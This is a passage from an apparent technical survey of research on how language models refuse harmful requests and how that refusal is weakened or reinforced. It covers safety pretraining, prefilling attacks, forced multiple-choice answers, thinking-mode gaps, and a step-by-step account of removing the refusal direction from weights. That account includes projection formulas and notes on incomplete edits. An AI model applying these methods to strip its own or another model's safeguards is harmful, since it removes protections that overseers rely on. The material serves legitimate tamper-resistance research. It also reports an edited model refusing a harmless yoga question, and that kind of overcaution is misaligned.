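They then inserted a special token, or tag, at random positions in text that had scored as unsafe, adding tags equal to 5% of the text's length. Safe text never contained the tag. The model learned to predict it like any other token, with no change to the training loss. If the model learned this perfectly, it would give the tag a probability of about 5% in the middle of harmful text and almost zero elsewhere. The probability therefore indicates how harmful the text looks so far. Maini and colleagues also tried tagging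 3% and 10% of positions, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

After pretraining, the models went through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on conversations. This included ordinary refusal training for every model. The models with tags also trained on some tagged harmful replies, so that they would keep associating the tags with harmful content.

### One step of Safe Beam Search

The tags affect replies through Safe Beam Search, a modified version of a standard way to generate text. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial replies, called beams, and at each step extends them and keeps the most probable results. Safe Beam Search first removes the candidates that look most harmful:

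1. Extend each of the k beams with its N most likely next tokens, which gives k × N candidates.
2. Run the model on each candidate and read the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Keep the k most probable of the rest.

Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's flat, with k = 2 and N = 3. The two beams so far are "First", with a probability of 0.50, and "I", with 0.20. Multiplying each by the probability of the next word gives six candidates (all the numbers are invented):

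| Candidate | Overall probability | Probability of the tag next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First find | 0.250 | 4.1% | Discarded |
| First check | 0.150 | 3.2% | Discarded |
| I would | 0.100 | 2.4% | Discarded |
| I can't | 0.060 | 0.2% | Kept |
| First ask | 0.050 | 0.6% | Kept |
| I am | 0.020 | 0.3% | Too improbable |

Ordinary beam search would keep "First find" and "First check", whereas Safe Beam Search keeps "I can't" and "First ask". The same process repeats for the next word. The model's weights and the probabilities it computes are the same in both cases.

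The rule always discards half of the candidates, however high or low their tag probabilities are. Half therefore survive even if all of them are harmful, so the method relies on the model giving some safe continuation a fairly high probability. If all of them are harmless, small random differences in the tag's probability may decide which half is discarded. The search also takes more computing than ordinary beam search, because it runs the model on every candidate instead of only on the k beams it keeps.

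### How much protection is in the weights

Maini and colleagues measured attack success at three stages. They prompted the base models with the beginnings of harmful texts, which the models could continue. After instruction tuning, they tested the models on four standard sets of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, which is unrelated to safety, and tested them on the same requests again.

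| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The paper's main claim is that attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4% (8.3% in the chart), but this drop combines changes to the weights with a change of decoder, the software that chooses tokens from the model's probabilities. With ordinary decoding, safety pretraining lowers the rate by 15.8 points, to 23.0%. The remaining 14.7 points, almost half of the improvement, appear only with Safe Beam Search. People who run the model on their own machines choose the decoder, so 23.0% is the relevant figure for them.

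Users may lose this protection without meaning to. The model card for locuslab's publicly downloadable *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct* shows how to load the model with a standard library, and such libraries don't use Safe Beam Search unless someone adds it. The download's name lists rephrasing, refusals and moral education but not tags. If this version was trained without tags, Safe Beam Search would have no meaningful tag probability to use.

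A test of the finished model can mislead. After instruction tuning, all three attack success rates were below 2%, but one round of harmless training then separated them by 30 points. Maini and colleagues describe the rise for the safety-pretrained models as marginal and say that attack success nearly quadrupled for the standard one. Neither description matches their figures. The standard model's rate rose about 24-fold, and the safety-pretrained model's rose from 0.7% to 23.0% with ordinary decoding.

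The mathematics training seems to have undone most of the refusal training in every model. Afterward, the rate was 88% of the base model's for standard pretraining, 80% for safety pretraining and 72% with Safe Beam Search. These comparisons are rough, because the base models faced a different kind of prompt. Still, safety pretraining seems to have helped mainly by giving the model a safer base to fall back to, and much less by making its later refusal training last.

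That safer starting point is in the weights, so unlike a decoder, it counts toward tamper resistance. But fine-tuning on GSM8K is a mild test. Someone trying to remove SafeLM's refusals would choose training examples for that purpose, or edit the activations or weights directly.

### What each change to the data contributed

Maini and colleagues also added their measures one at a time and repeated the test after fine-tuning on mathematics. They don't always state which decoder produced a result, but most results can be matched with the figures above.

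| Pretraining data | Attack success | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | Ordinary |
| Safe data only (score 0) | 43.8% | Ordinary |
| Safe data and rephrased text | 33.6% | Ordinary |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% | Ordinary |
| The same, with moral education | 23.0% | Ordinary |
| Safety pretraining with tags | About 8% | Safe Beam Search |
| Standard pretraining, with tags only in instruction tuning | About 30% | Not stated |

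The first and fifth results are the same as those for ordinary decoding in the earlier comparison, and the results between them belong to the same series. The 8% is the earlier Safe Beam Search result. The paper's text gives 20.0% for moral education, but both of its charts show 23.0%, which is probably correct.

Removing all the unsafe text from the training data made the model 5 points easier to attack. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that never sees harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The result concerns general willingness to comply, so it doesn't settle whether filtering out specific dangerous knowledge works. A model trained only on safe data may also know less that an attacker could use.

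Adding rephrased text lowered attack success the most, by 10.2 points compared with safe data alone. Adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5 points. Moral education lowered it by only 2.1 points according to the paper's charts, or 5.1 according to its text, although the paper credits it with the largest gain. The moral lessons might have achieved more on their own, because they were added last and retold the same refusals in another form.

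The evidence for putting tags in pretraining is weaker than the difference between 8% and 30% suggests. Maini and colleagues conclude from this difference that tags added only in instruction tuning are brittle. But the model with the 30% rate had standard pretraining. It lacked the rephrased text, refusals and moral lessons, which had lowered attack success by about 16 points on their own. It may also have used ordinary decoding. A fair test would train two models on the same data, change only when the tags appear, and use the same decoding for both.

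There is also no evidence here that tags make a model safer for someone who doesn't use Safe Beam Search, and this gap matters more for open-weight models. The 23.0% for safety pretraining in the first comparison is also the result for the model with moral education and no tags. Either the tags made no difference with ordinary decoding, or both figures come from a single model without tags.

All these models are also weak by current standards. They scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. The safety measures had little effect on general ability: across nine benchmarks, models trained on raw data averaged 42.8%, and those trained with all the changes to the text averaged 42.9%. It is uncertain whether the same would hold for a model that knows enough to be dangerous.

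### When in pretraining to start

SafeLM's training included the safety measures from the start. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, asked whether this was the best time to introduce them. They trained models of the same size and design on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they added the rephrased text, refusals and, in one version, tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training. They trained a fourth model, labelled 100%, on safe text only.

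They then compared Safe Beam Search with ordinary sampling from the ten most likely tokens. The best starting point depended on the decoder:

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimized adversarial prompts | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

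With ordinary sampling, the base model that had seen only safe text was the least safe of the four, which agrees with the earlier result for safe-only data. The result after mathematics fine-tuning is less clear than it looks in the table, because the paper gives different preferred starting points: about 20% in the text, 0% or 20% in the chart caption, and 20% to 60% in the abstract.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety measures more deeply once it has learned basic language and facts. But Safe Beam Search works only if the model reliably links the tag to harmful text, and an early start gives the model longer to learn that link. Sam and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to tell safe text from harmful text using the models' internal activations. The classifiers did best on models that had seen tags from the start. The tags therefore leave a clearer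 distinction between safe and harmful text in the weights, though a model can make that distinction and still answer a harmful request.

The difference between the decoders may partly reflect a difference between the models. Sam and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used tags and Safe Beam Search, and another that used neither. If the results for ordinary sampling come from the models without tags, the two columns differ in training as well as decoding. Models with an earlier start also saw more safety data. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer, so the amount cannot be the whole explanation. Their error bars come from repeated sampling of replies and don't show how much the results would change if they pretrained each model again. With only four starting points, some of the pattern could be due to chance.

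An algorithm optimized the adversarial prompts separately for each model, and a later start improved robustness to them only when the model used Safe Beam Search. The paper's discussion presents this robustness as a general benefit of starting later, but someone who runs an open-weight model with ordinary sampling would see little of it.

A later start had no clear advantage in general ability. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2% for a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20% and 35.6% at 60%, compared with 36.1% for safe text only. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the score fell from 12.7% for the earliest start to 5.8% for a start at 60%. Earlier starts led to slightly fewer refusals of harmless requests with ordinary sampling and slightly more with Safe Beam Search, though in the latter case the answers that the models did give were more helpful.

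A company that hosts its model controls the decoder, so it can choose the starting point that suits Safe Beam Search. For a developer who plans to publish the weights, the results with ordinary sampling are the better guide, and they weakly favour starting at about 20%.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes another way to teach a model to recognize harmful text during pretraining. Short comments on the safety of the preceding text are inserted regularly into the training data, so that the model learns to write such comments itself. In tests on models with 1.7 billion parameters, this improved their ability to classify text as safe or unsafe and substantially reduced the success of attacks, both while the model runs and through fine-tuning. The reduction in successful attacks is more relevant to tamper resistance, because an attacker who fine-tunes a model can change its weights as well as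 its decoder.

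## Why the first words of a reply carry so much of the refusal

Most chat models have no trained gating token, but the ordinary words at the start of a reply can act like one. A reply that opens with "I cannot" nearly always goes on to refuse, and one that opens by agreeing usually goes on to help. This happens because a model tends to stay consistent with the text already in its reply. Anyone who controls inference can therefore influence whether the model refuses by prefilling those first words.

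Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply and leaves the model's later behaviour close to the base model's. They call this weakness shallow safety alignment.

### Refusal words work on base models too

Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which have had no refusal training, and set the opening words of each reply. GPT-4 judged which replies were harmful.

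| Opening words | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None fixed | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting a base model's reply with just two words of refusal cut the share of harmful replies by about three-quarters or more. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that someone who starts to refuse seldom goes on to help. Safety training can therefore work just by making a refusal opening likely. The finished chat models fit this pattern. Llama 2's chat model opened 96.1% of its replies to the same instructions with one of two phrases, and Gemma's opened 96.7% with a single phrase.

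The formula for refuse tokens also applies here, with q as the probability of a refusal opening and b as the refusal rate after any other opening. Ordinary safety tests again provide almost no information about b, because q is close to 1 in them.

### Measuring the difference token by token

To see how far into a reply the training changes a model's predictions, Qi and colleagues gave a chat model and its base model harmful requests with complete harmful answers. At position k, each model reads the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, then gives its probabilities for the next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p, q) from the red flag loss measures how much the two models' predictions differ at that position, with the chat model's probabilities as p and the base model's as q. Because the answer is fixed, the chat model is tested on text that it would seldom produce itself.

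Suppose there are only two tokens, one that leads toward refusing and one that leads toward helping, and the harmful answer is two helping tokens long. (The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.)

| Position | Base model: refuse, help | Chat model: refuse, help | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.98, 0.02 | 1.48 |
| 2, after one helping token | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.01 |

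The first divergence is 0.98 × log(0.98/0.20) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.80), or 1.48. The second is 0.15 × log(0.15/0.10) + 0.85 × log(0.85/0.90), or 0.01. The base model gives the whole harmful answer with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, and the chat model with probability 0.02 × 0.85 = 0.017, so the chat model looks about 40 times safer. If a user sets the first token to a compliant one, the probabilities become 0.90 and 0.85, and the chat model is only slightly safer than the base model.

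Real models are less extreme, but in both Llama 2 and Gemma the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues point out that the divergence measures how much training changed the model at each position, not whether the change made it safer there. Attack tests are needed to determine that.

A related pattern appears in diffusion language models, which fill in a whole reply over many passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), refusal phrases were concentrated in the first 8% of passes and the first 2–8% of positions. The result for passes is more informative than the result for positions, because refusal phrases normally come at the start of a reply, but these models don't have to fill in the start first.

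### Why training stops so early

Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to the training data. People who write example refusals don't start with a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. Preference training scores the model's own replies, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, training rarely penalizes what it would write after a different opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. With the usual training loss, −log p, the gradient on the target token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a refusal's first word starts with a probability of 0.1, its gradient has size 0.9. If the base model already gives a later word in the refusal a probability of 0.99, that word's gradient has size only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks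 in this way if later tokens become almost certain.

Their measurements on two Llama models show later tokens with probabilities of around 0.5, not 0.99. At 0.5, the push from training is still more than half as strong as at 0.1. This mechanism therefore probably explains why training changes later positions less, but not why it would leave them unchanged. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also attribute the minimal changes at later positions to training dynamics.

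### One word in particular

In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability in Large Language Models*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the opening tokens of a refusal "safety trigger tokens". They collected refusals from eight models, and the first token was nearly always "I". It opened 86–88% of refusals from two older models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and every refusal from the other six, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

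They then used this pattern as a defence by making the model start every reply with a token from its usual refusal openings. Across eight kinds of adversarial prompt, this lowered the average attack success rate, measured by keyword matching, from 51% to 15% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 11% to 1% on Llama 2.

A control test shows that the choice of first word matters. On Vicuna, one kind of attack succeeded 88% of the time with no defence, 46% when every reply had to start with "Hi", and 6% when every reply had to start with a trigger token. GPT-4's harmfulness ratings of the replies fell from 4.64 to 3.46 to 1.34 on a scale from 1 to 5.

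Starting a reply with a trigger token doesn't force a refusal by itself. Llama 2's answers to ordinary requests were rated 4.05 out of 5 for quality when they had to begin with one, compared with 4.11 otherwise. The effects were larger on other tests. Gemma 2 refused 20.8% of XSTest's safe prompts instead of 12.0%, and Qwen2.5's score on a programming test fell from 72.0% to 63.4%, a loss that Gu and colleagues call extremely marginal.

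Gu and colleagues also suggest that advanced models have compressed their safety decisions into a single initial token, but their evidence doesn't establish this. A model may always open refusals with "I" out of habit, without its refusal depending on that word. Checking for dependence requires a test with a different opening, which they ran only on the two older models.

### When a test requires a letter

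Some test formats leave no room for a reply to open with a refusal. WMDP, a standard test of hazardous knowledge, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B these questions with and without the answer options, rewording 830 that depended on the options. They sampled each question without options ten times with Llama and eight times with Qwen, and counted refusals by keyword. For the multiple-choice version, they took the most likely next token and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal.

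Most of these questions don't provoke refusals, whether open-ended or multiple choice. Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended replies and Qwen in 1.3%. But when the questions that Llama refused in most of its ten open-ended runs were posed as multiple choice, it almost never refused them and answered them correctly about as often as the rest.

The instruction to reply with only a letter caused most of the drop in refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues isolated its effect on 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice. They measured refusal by the probability that the reply would start with "I", which opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. With only the question and options, that probability was about 0.5. Adding a sentence saying the question was multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. Requiring only a letter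 cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three wordings of this instruction had the same effect, and Qwen behaved similarly on a set of 40 questions.

Part of that drop is inevitable, because a model that follows an instruction to write a single letter has to make every other word unlikely, so the team also looked inside the models. In the open format, the refusal word gradually became more probable from about layer 11 of Llama's 32. When a letter was required, the model settled on one between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal word never rose. The team also switched off the ten attention heads (parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to the letters. The correct letter's probability fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the refusal word's rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same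 layers changed little. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect is small and did not appear in Qwen.

A multiple-choice score is therefore evidence of what a model knows, not of whether it would tell someone who asked. The format is useful for measuring dangerous knowledge in a model that still refuses, but it is a poor way to check for tampering, because a model that has lost its refusals could get the same score as before. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting results on open questions alongside multiple-choice scores. Answering with a letter isn't necessarily a safety failure, because a letter gives a malicious user much less than a written explanation.

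### Teaching a model to recover

If training never covers replies that start badly, one remedy is to add some. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, Llama 2 learned to refuse from the start as usual. In the other half it read the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k chosen at random from 1 to 100, and learned to break off and refuse:

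loss = −log p(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer)

They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers, so that its other behaviour would stay the same. GPT-4 judged the attack success rate:

| Test | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful start of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful start of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
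| Optimized adversarial prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model's MMLU score barely changed, from 46.3% to 46.6%. The improvement is in the weights, so it remains when a user changes the template or the decoder.

Recovery weakens as the harmful start gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 9B with harmful starts of 500 tokens. The original model refused at most 1.3% of the time on four sets of requests, while a version with recovery training refused 47–61% of the time. That is still far less protection than Qi and colleagues measured at 40 tokens. The two studies used different models and judges, so their results don't give an exact rate of decline.

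Lyu and colleagues think a harmful passage can redirect a reply even after a long refusal, which makes depth the wrong target. They place such passages at random points in refusals, pick the one the current model handles worst and train the model to return to refusing. This training made models more robust to such interruptions and kept them competitive against more familiar attacks.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead introduces the preference-training examples in stages. This suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as the standard method overall, and 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100. Models trained this way also resisted prefilling better.

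Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, can go wrong in the thinking as well as in the reply. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made models continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning. When those words came from the least safe model in the group, the average share of safe answers from four other models fell by 36%.

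Their remedy, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning. For half of the safety prompts, the model has to continue from flawed reasoning written by another model. This reasoning is unsafe if the request is harmful and overcautious if the request is harmless. The model earns a reward only if its final answer is appropriate. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that GPT-4o judged safe after flawed reasoning.

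| Model | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | 49.2% | 80.5% | 98.1% |

The Llama model also scored higher for helpfulness on XSTest's harmless prompts than it did after ordinary reinforcement learning, 91.9 compared with 78.0. When Peng and colleagues supplied safe reasoning in training instead of flawed reasoning, the model ended up less safe than with no supplied reasoning, presumably because it could earn the reward by continuing what it was given. Supplying flawed reasoning for every harmful prompt was also worse than supplying it for half of them, because the model got no practice at starting safely by itself.

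None of these results shows that recovery training survives further fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found their version only slightly more durable than the original, and still vulnerable to training on harmful examples. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, co-author Prateek Mittal calls deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient.

### Checks that need a cooperating decoder

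Zhang and colleagues make refusal possible throughout a reply without changing the model's weights. Every 100 tokens or so, the software copies the conversation and adds the template's marker for the start of a new assistant reply to the copy. If the model begins to refuse within the next 20 tokens, the software stops the real reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues. A faster version runs a simple classifier on the activations at the inserted marker, and it kept refusal close to 100% when replies began with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text.

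The classifier works because the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless replies, even when its words don't reveal the difference. A linear classifier applied at the inserted marker told the two apart with over 99.5% accuracy on validation data. Accuracy was lower at the last ordinary token of the reply. So alignment can be shallow in what a model writes while its activations still indicate harm much later.

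*Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025) combines the two approaches. The model learns to assess the request and the text it has generated so far, and the decoder uses that assessment throughout the reply. This adds less than 0.2x overhead.

Running the weights with an ordinary decoder removes all of the protection from Zhang and colleagues' method, as it does with Safe Beam Search. It also removes the forced first token, which Gu and colleagues themselves describe as a server-side defence. Li and Kim's learned assessment would stay in the weights, but the decoder would no longer act on it.

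### Thinking mode as an accidental switch

Hybrid models such as Qwen3 have control tokens that turn written reasoning on or off. Developers trained these tokens to trade speed for accuracy, not to control refusal. The tokens also don't fully separate the two modes. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still reasons with thinking off, although it solved only 24% of a set of competition math problems that way, compared with 63% with thinking on.

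Any effect of thinking mode on refusal would be a side effect, and the measurements conflict. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), turning thinking on raised the share of harmful answers to 2,000 requests from 35.4% to 41.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 30.9% to 41.5% for Qwen3-32B. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) included the same two models, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and found that non-compliance changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made the smallest Qwen3 model and the 235-billion-parameter one riskier but mid-sized ones safer.

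The results may conflict partly because the studies counted different things. Harmful answers can increase without a matching fall in refusals if the answers a model already gives become more detailed. The difficulty of the requests probably matters too, since a model that refuses nearly every request in both modes will show little difference between them.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Two Modes*, found the largest gap, in models that take images as well as text. On a hard set of harmful inputs, thinking raised the attack success rate by 19.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B, 21.8 for Qwen3.5-9B and 14.3 for Gemma-4-E4B. On an easier set, it raised the rate by 5.6 to 12.0 points. Between 24.7% and 30.8% of the hard inputs got a safe reply in one mode and an unsafe one in the other. Some of that disagreement must be chance, because the team sampled only one reply per mode. But inputs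 that got an unsafe reply only with thinking on were about four to six times as common as those that got one only with thinking off, which chance can't easily explain.

Anyone who runs the model can choose the weaker mode, so Wang and colleagues count an input as safe only if the replies in both modes are safe. By that standard, the three models handled 41–45% of the hard inputs safely. Training both modes together raised this to 68–73% and narrowed the gap between modes to 2.8–3.8 percentage points, but the share of harmless requests the models answered fell by 5 to 8 points in both modes. This protection is in the weights, so switching modes doesn't remove it.

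Thinking does not seem to make models better at deciding what to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) sampled replies from four open-weight models, 32 per request with thinking and 32 without. The majority outcome was the same in both modes for 70–97% of requests. Where it differed, thinking tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3 7B and Phi-4 comply with more requests, both harmful and harmless, and tended to make gpt-oss-20b refuse more of both.

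Whether the model would refuse was largely predictable before any visible reasoning. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations at the first thinking token, and it ranked a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one 84–95% of the time. The token's text was almost no help in predicting refusal. The signal in the activations rose sharply near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The opening of a reply can therefore reflect a decision already present in the activations, although the prefilling and flawed-reasoning tests show that different opening text can still overturn it.

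## Removing the refusal direction from activations or weights

Before a model writes its first word, its activations often indicate whether it will refuse. Someone who can alter those activations can try to remove the refusal, and someone who can edit the weights can make the change permanent. Neither method needs further training or examples of harmful answers, so both can take fewer resources than fine-tuning.

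### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations on a set of harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which gave a vector pointing from typical harmless activations toward typical harmful ones. They computed such vectors at many places in the model and kept the one that controlled refusal best.

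Removing this refusal direction from the activations made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests and give many more unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests as well. One Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Refusal in these models therefore depended on the direction, and adding the direction was enough to cause it.

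Arditi and colleagues excluded directions very close to the model's output, because removing one might only stop the model from writing the words that usually open a refusal, such as "I". They don't claim to know what the direction they chose represents. It could stand for refusal, harm or danger, or for something with no simple name.

After the edit, some models still refused some requests, but mostly when they had a system prompt. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of 159 requests with its default system prompt, which contains safety instructions, and to 79.9% without it. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B, at 79.2% with it and 74.8% without it. Anyone who runs the model can delete the system prompt, so the results without it are a better measure of tamper resistance.

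Arditi and colleagues estimated that editing a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5 in computing. In the largest model of each family, MMLU scores changed by at most 1.4 points, while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The edited models did not always give harmful answers. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, an edited Gemma model described something close to a bath bomb.

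### The projection in two dimensions

Directional ablation, also called abliteration, removes whatever part of an activation lies along the refusal direction. For an activation h and a refusal direction r of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h multiplies the matching coordinates of the two vectors and adds the results. It measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts that much of r from h.

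Take r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Suppose a harmful request produces the activation (5, 3) and a harmless one produces (2, −1).

| Request | h | r·h | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (5, 3) | 5.4 | (1.76, −1.32) |
| Harmless | (2, −1) | 0.4 | (1.76, −1.32) |

The two activations differed only along r, so they end up identical, and the rest of the model must process both requests the same way. Adding 5r to the harmless activation would turn it into the harmful one.

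Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and harmful requests differ from harmless ones along many directions. The projection removes only one of these, so the model keeps nearly all its information about the request, including what it needs to answer. It loses anything else stored along r. The edit can also affect ordinary replies because it changes harmless activations, as it did slightly in the example.

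### Why editing the weights can give the same result

The residual stream is a running total, so nothing can appear in it along r unless some part of the model puts it there. Each part that writes to the stream does so through a matrix of weights W, which turns the part's internal values t into the vector Wt. To apply the projection to the matrix itself, replace W with

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

where rᵀW is a row of numbers showing how far each input pushes the output along r. For any t, the new output is

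W′t = Wt − r(r·Wt)

This is the old output with its component along r already removed.

The original model, with its activations ablated after every addition, computes the same next-token probabilities as the edited model with no intervention. Both start from the same vector, which has no component along r. The first layer therefore receives the same stream in both, computes the same t and adds the same projected output. The second layer then also receives the same stream, and so on through the last layer. Arditi and colleagues prove this equivalence in an appendix, so their results for ablated activations also describe the edited weights.

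Editing the weights is more convenient in practice than ablating activations, which requires special software every time the model runs. Anyone can save the edited weights, share them and run them with ordinary software.

### When a partial edit falls short

The proof requires editing everything that writes to the residual stream, including the table that turns tokens into vectors and any constants a layer adds. Suppose three parts of a model add 2, 3 and 1 units along the refusal direction r. Editing all three leaves nothing along r. If only the first two are edited, the third still writes along r, though it may add more or less than 1 unit because it now reads a different stream. Ablating activations at a single layer can also be incomplete, since later layers can write the direction back.

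A less obvious gap occurs in models that rescale each part's output, one coordinate at a time, before adding it to the stream. This rescaling can bring back some of the direction that the edit removed. Suppose an edited matrix produces (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r = (0.6, 0.8). If the model then doubles the second coordinate, the result is (0.8, −1.2), whose dot product with r is −0.48.

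*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares older and newer releases of several open-weight models. Four of the eight larger models rescale outputs in this way. In those four, an edit with a simple correction for the rescaling left refusal 3 to 20 percentage points lower than the same edit without it, so some of their apparent resistance came from their design rather than from safety training.

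### How far one direction explains refusal

Later studies disagree about whether one direction is enough. According to Young's literature review, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that affect refusal, and another group reported that removing several directions worked better than removing one. But Joad and colleagues found distinct refusal directions that had nearly the same effect on behaviour. A single direction can control refusal even when a model represents it along many, so finding several directions doesn't show that an attacker has to remove them all.

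*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, October 2026) examined 18 pairs of base and chat models to study whether the refusal direction represents the harm in a request or the decision to refuse it. In each layer of these models, the attention part first writes information from earlier tokens to the residual stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part then processes each position separately and writes its own output to the stream.

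To find where models represent harmfulness, the team trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using either attention outputs or MLP outputs alone. Averaged over layers, the classifiers did better on attention outputs in all 36 models. They did no better on chat models than on base models, so the ability to recognize harmful requests was present before refusal training.

To see where the model turns toward refusing, they converted the residual stream into logits z partway through the model and computed

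S = log Σ exp(z of refusal words) − log Σ exp(z of compliance words)

The change in S when one part of the model adds its output shows how far that part pushes the model toward a refusal. The difference between harmful and harmless requests is the average change for harmful ones minus the average for harmless ones. By this measure, chat training strengthened the MLPs' push toward refusal in all 18 pairs. The median share of that push from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

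Some of that concentration in the late layers is expected, because S is based on the words that begin a reply, and a model's next word is settled in its last layers. But in chat models the MLPs' push toward refusal words was 4.2 times as large as their push toward matched sets of control words, compared with 1.1 times in base models. This suggests that the MLPs didn't simply push harder toward every word.

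The causal tests are better evidence that the two stages are linked. Weng and colleagues copied attention outputs from a harmful request into a run on a similar harmless one, then repeated the run with the original outputs of selected later MLPs restored. The table shows how many of 100 harmless requests each model refused with written reasoning turned off.

| Model | Unchanged | Attention copied | Attention copied, MLPs restored |
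|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In Gemma and Qwen3, information about harm seems to travel from attention to the later MLPs, which turn it into a refusal. It is less certain which of the later MLPs matter. In Gemma, restoring a random set of them blocked 74–84% of the change in S, nearly as much as the 82–87% for the selected set. In Qwen3-8B, the selected set blocked 65–69%, compared with about 30% for a random set. Qwen3.5-9B was an exception, since copying its attention outputs left its refusals unchanged.

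These results are consistent with the earlier finding. Attention and MLPs write to the same residual stream, so many parts of a model could act through one shared direction. Removing that direction would break the link between recognizing harm and refusing, but the model could still recognize harm. The results do make the name "refusal direction" less certain, because the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests can contain signals for both recognizing harm and refusing.

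### SafeLM's checkpoints

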